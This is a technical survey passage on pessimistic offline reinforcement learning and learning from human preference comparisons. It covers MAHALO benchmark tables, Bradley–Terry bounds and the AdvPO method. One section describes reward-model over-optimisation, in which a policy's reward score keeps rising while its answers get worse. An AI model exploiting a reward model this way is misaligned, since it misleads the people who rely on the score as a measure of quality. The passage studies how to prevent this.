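Li and colleagues tested MAHALO on the three D4RL locomotion robots. The action log had 3.4 million transitions of mixed quality. In four scenarios, the learner also received about ten expert trajectories, which contained states alone, states and actions, states and rewards, or all three. In the fifth, it had no expert data but received rewards for 1% of the mixed log. Each score below is an average over ten random seeds, with MAHALO's score listed first and the fixed reward predictor's second. Both methods use ATAC to learn the policy.

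| Extra data | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert states | 104.7 / 97.5 | 88.6 / 77.2 | 61.2 / 36.0 |
| Expert states and actions | 104.1 / 97.9 | 89.0 / 77.7 | 55.0 / 23.2 |
| Expert states and rewards | 106.5 / 105.7 | 96.7 / 97.3 | 50.4 / 68.7 |
| Expert states, actions and rewards | 87.7 / 105.6 | 103.2 / 98.3 | 48.4 / 64.4 |
| Rewards for 1% of the mixed log | 103.1 / 101.7 | 95.0 / 94.6 | 68.3 / 68.7 |

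MAHALO beats the fixed predictor in all six comparisons without real rewards, by 84 to 68 on average. With real rewards, the fixed predictor is ahead by 89 to 84. Adversarial reward training therefore helped when the labels were uninformative, but hurt on HalfCheetah when ten expert trajectories with true rewards were available. Ordinary regression apparently generalised well enough from those rewards that lowering the predicted rewards only made the learner too cautious.

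The fixed predictor scored 97.5 on Hopper from expert states, although its reward was probably close to constant. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so even a constant reward favours staying upright. HalfCheetah has no such rule, which may explain why the predictor did much worse there.

UDS, a simple alternative that gives every unlabelled transition zero reward, failed badly when only 1% of the log had rewards, scoring 1.0 on Hopper and 0.0 on Walker2d. MAHALO can instead identify unlabelled transitions that resemble labelled ones.

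Li and colleagues ran each method with five values of $\beta$ and reported the best for each task. As in other D4RL experiments, this choice relied on information that an offline learner would lack.

They also used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing an object or pressing a handle. The action log held 300 trajectories from a noisy controller, and the expert data held 100. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged here over five tasks. The last column is for ATAC trained only on the steps with both actions and rewards. For imitation, this means giving the expert's steps the maximum reward.

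| Extra data | MAHALO | Fixed predictor | ATAC on labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert states | 80.6 | 45.7 | – |
| Expert states and actions | 73.8 | 40.9 | 86.8 |
| Expert states and rewards | 84.5 | 80.9 | – |
| Expert states, actions and rewards | 81.5 | 84.9 | 96.5 |
| Rewards for half of the noisy log | 81.1 | 83.2 | 80.6 |

The pattern from D4RL also appears here, but ignoring the noisy data often worked better than using it. On the reaching task with full expert data, ATAC succeeded 98.4% of the time and MAHALO 39.2%. ATAC succeeded only 51.6% of the time when it trained on a fully labelled action log, so missing rewards don't explain the gap. MAHALO is most useful when the expert's actions are missing, since ATAC then has no complete steps to learn from.

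### Comparisons determine only differences

Sometimes no log contains rewards, and people only indicate which of two results they prefer. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that each trajectory $\tau$ has a reward $r(\tau)$, and that people prefer $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine a policy's absolute value. This makes absolute pessimism unreliable. Suppose people have compared answer A with B and answer C with D many times, but never across the pairs. The log shows that A is better than B by 2 and C better than D by 3, on a scale from 0 to 10.

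| Answer | True reward | Lowest surviving reward | Lowest surviving gain over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −8 |

A learner that maximises the lowest reward picks C, which is worth 3. With B as a reference, it picks A, which is worth 9. If the reference gives B and D equally often, the learner does best by giving A and C equally often, which gains exactly 2.5 under every reward function consistent with the data.

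Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for rewards $\theta^\top\phi$ that are linear in known features $\phi$. They fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood and keep every $\theta$ in an ellipsoid around it. The lowest value of a policy with average features $\bar\phi_\pi$, relative to a reference vector $v$, then has a closed form:

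$$(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; b\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the feature differences between compared answers, plus a small multiple of the identity, and $b$ is the size of the ellipsoid. The penalty is large in directions that the comparisons don't cover. For example, comparing two answers with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ gives no information about the first coordinate. With $v = 0$, the penalty for either answer can be arbitrarily large, but with $v = (1,0)$ the first coordinate cancels. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference $v$.

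They also construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Similarly, in the earlier two-option bandit, a longer log did not prevent the loss from choosing the option with the higher observed average reward.

### General reward functions and whole trajectories

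Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the ellipsoid with a likelihood test, like the one for transition models. They keep every reward function in a general class whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is close to the best, and solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_r\;\bigl\{J_r(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\bigr\},$$

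where $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference distribution over trajectories. They recommend the distribution that produced one side of the logged pairs. With high probability, the learned policy is then at least as good as the policy behind that data. Cheng and colleagues subtract a similar term in ATAC to protect against badly chosen settings, but here the subtraction is needed because of what comparisons measure.

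For other comparators, the possible loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons. It is proportional to a coverage coefficient and to a factor $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward differences. $\kappa$ is about 5 if trajectory rewards range from 0 to 1, and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. The model predicts that people prefer the better result 99.995% of the time when the rewards differ by 10 and 99.97% of the time when they differ by 8, so these two differences are hard to tell apart using a log of comparisons.

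Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories also requires broader coverage than learning from rewards for each step. For example, a log might cover two steps with actions $a$ and $b$, and compare only the sequences $ab$ and $ba$. Each action makes up half the data at each step, so the policy that always chooses $a$ has a per-step concentrability coefficient of 2. But the two sequences tie if $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns 0 at both steps, and they also tie if those rewards are swapped, so no amount of this data can determine whether $aa$ earns 2 or 0.

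Zhan and colleagues prove that for any per-step coverage coefficient $C$ above 1, there are problems where every method loses at least a constant multiple of the smaller of $C-1$ and 1, however long the log is. A guarantee therefore has to depend on how well the log covers entire trajectories, and the coefficient that measures this can be as large as $C^H$ for $H$ steps.

If the transitions are also unknown, Zhan and colleagues add a version space of transition models and minimise over both sets. This adds a second term to the loss, which needs only per-step coverage. The requirement on rewards also weakens if people compare single actions by their long-run value under optimal play. For such comparisons, they choose the action with the highest fitted value, without pessimism, and prove a guarantee when the best action is usually ahead by a clear margin.

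### Over-optimised reward models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network fitted to human comparisons of answers. As training continues, the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with AdvPO, a version of the max-min problem that needs little enough computation to be practical for large networks.

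AdvPO treats the reward model's last layer as a linear function of features computed by the earlier layers. It keeps those features fixed and searches an ellipsoid of last-layer weights for the weights that give the policy the lowest gain over a set of reference answers. The solution has the same closed form as in Zhu and colleagues' method, so training needs no separate adversary. AdvPO also keeps the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model.

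Most earlier methods train several reward models and lower the score of each answer on which the models disagree. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than such pointwise penalties, because errors on different answers can cancel. However, their ellipsoid can be too narrow in directions that appear in many answers but are not covered by any comparison, because it measures coverage by the features of individual answers. Zhu and colleagues instead use differences between compared answers.

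In a synthetic test, a 13-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement, while the policy and the reward model used to train it had 7 billion parameters each. Under PPO, the standard training algorithm, the policy's score from the smaller reward model kept rising, but its rating from the larger one eventually fell. AdvPO largely avoided this decline.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences from two datasets, Anthropic HH (dialogues) and TL;DR (summaries of posts). GPT-4 and human judges compared the resulting answers in pairs. The table gives the percentages of AdvPO's wins, ties and losses.

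| Opponent | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Ensemble with a penalty per answer | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO's uncertainty, as a penalty per answer | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The comparisons in the last two rows support both parts of the method, the minimum over whole reward functions and the reference. But on TL;DR, AdvPO's lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference answers, which are high-quality in that dataset. Much of the improvement there may come from these answers rather than from pessimism.

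### Choosing what to ask

*OPRIDE* (2026) also uses a confidence set of reward functions to decide which comparisons to request. It selects candidate policies by their pessimistic values, finds the two whose relative value varies most across the set, runs both, and asks a person to compare the results. In the example with four answers, A could be anywhere from 8 worse to 7 better than C, so comparing those two would be far more informative than comparing A with B again. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as the inverse square root of the amount of logged data and another that shrinks at the same rate in the number of questions.

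*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to build a set of policies that contains the expert's with high probability. The set's radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Online preference comparisons then narrow the set, and more demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed because the set starts smaller.

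### When every answer has a minimum of zero

Hanneke and colleagues examine whether a pessimistic learner can pick a good answer from a pool generated by a language model. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the model produces a good answer with probability at least $\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.2$, a pool of 19 answers contains a good one more than 97.5% of the time. The learner can therefore discard any reward function that gives 0 to every answer in the pool, then score each answer by the lowest reward it receives from the remaining functions.

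This works for some classes of reward functions. Suppose each question has a known ranking of answers, and every reward function in the class accepts the answers above some unknown cut-off. Any function that accepts at least one answer in the pool must accept the highest-ranked answer there, so the minimum reward for that answer is 1.

The counterexample has infinitely many questions with two possible answers each. Under every reward function, one answer to each question must be good, and the other may be good or bad. The answer that must be good is the first one on every question except one, where it is the second.

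If the training data have not revealed the exception, a new question with both answers in the pool could be ordinary or exceptional. Each answer is therefore bad under some function consistent with the data, and both minima are zero, as in the earlier discussion of minimising over whole functions. Relative pessimism does not help if the reference policy picks each answer half the time, because switching to either one could lose ½.

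Yet the problem is easy, because always choosing the first answer fails on at most one question, and if that question is common, it will probably appear in the training data. The minimum does not reflect this because every new question is the exception under some surviving function, which brings the first answer's score down to zero.

Hanneke and colleagues replace pessimism with a tournament. The learner uses the training data to fit a rule that predicts which of two answers is good when exactly one of them is. It applies the rule to every pair in the pool and returns the answer with the most wins. If the pool has $B$ bad answers and the rule is right on every pair with one good and one bad answer, each good answer wins at least $B$ times and each bad one at most $B-1$ times.

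They prove that the tournament succeeds with enough data whenever the class has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class contains every possible way of marking one answer in each pair good and the other bad. If the dimension is infinite, no method can learn the class. In the counterexample, the dimension is 1.
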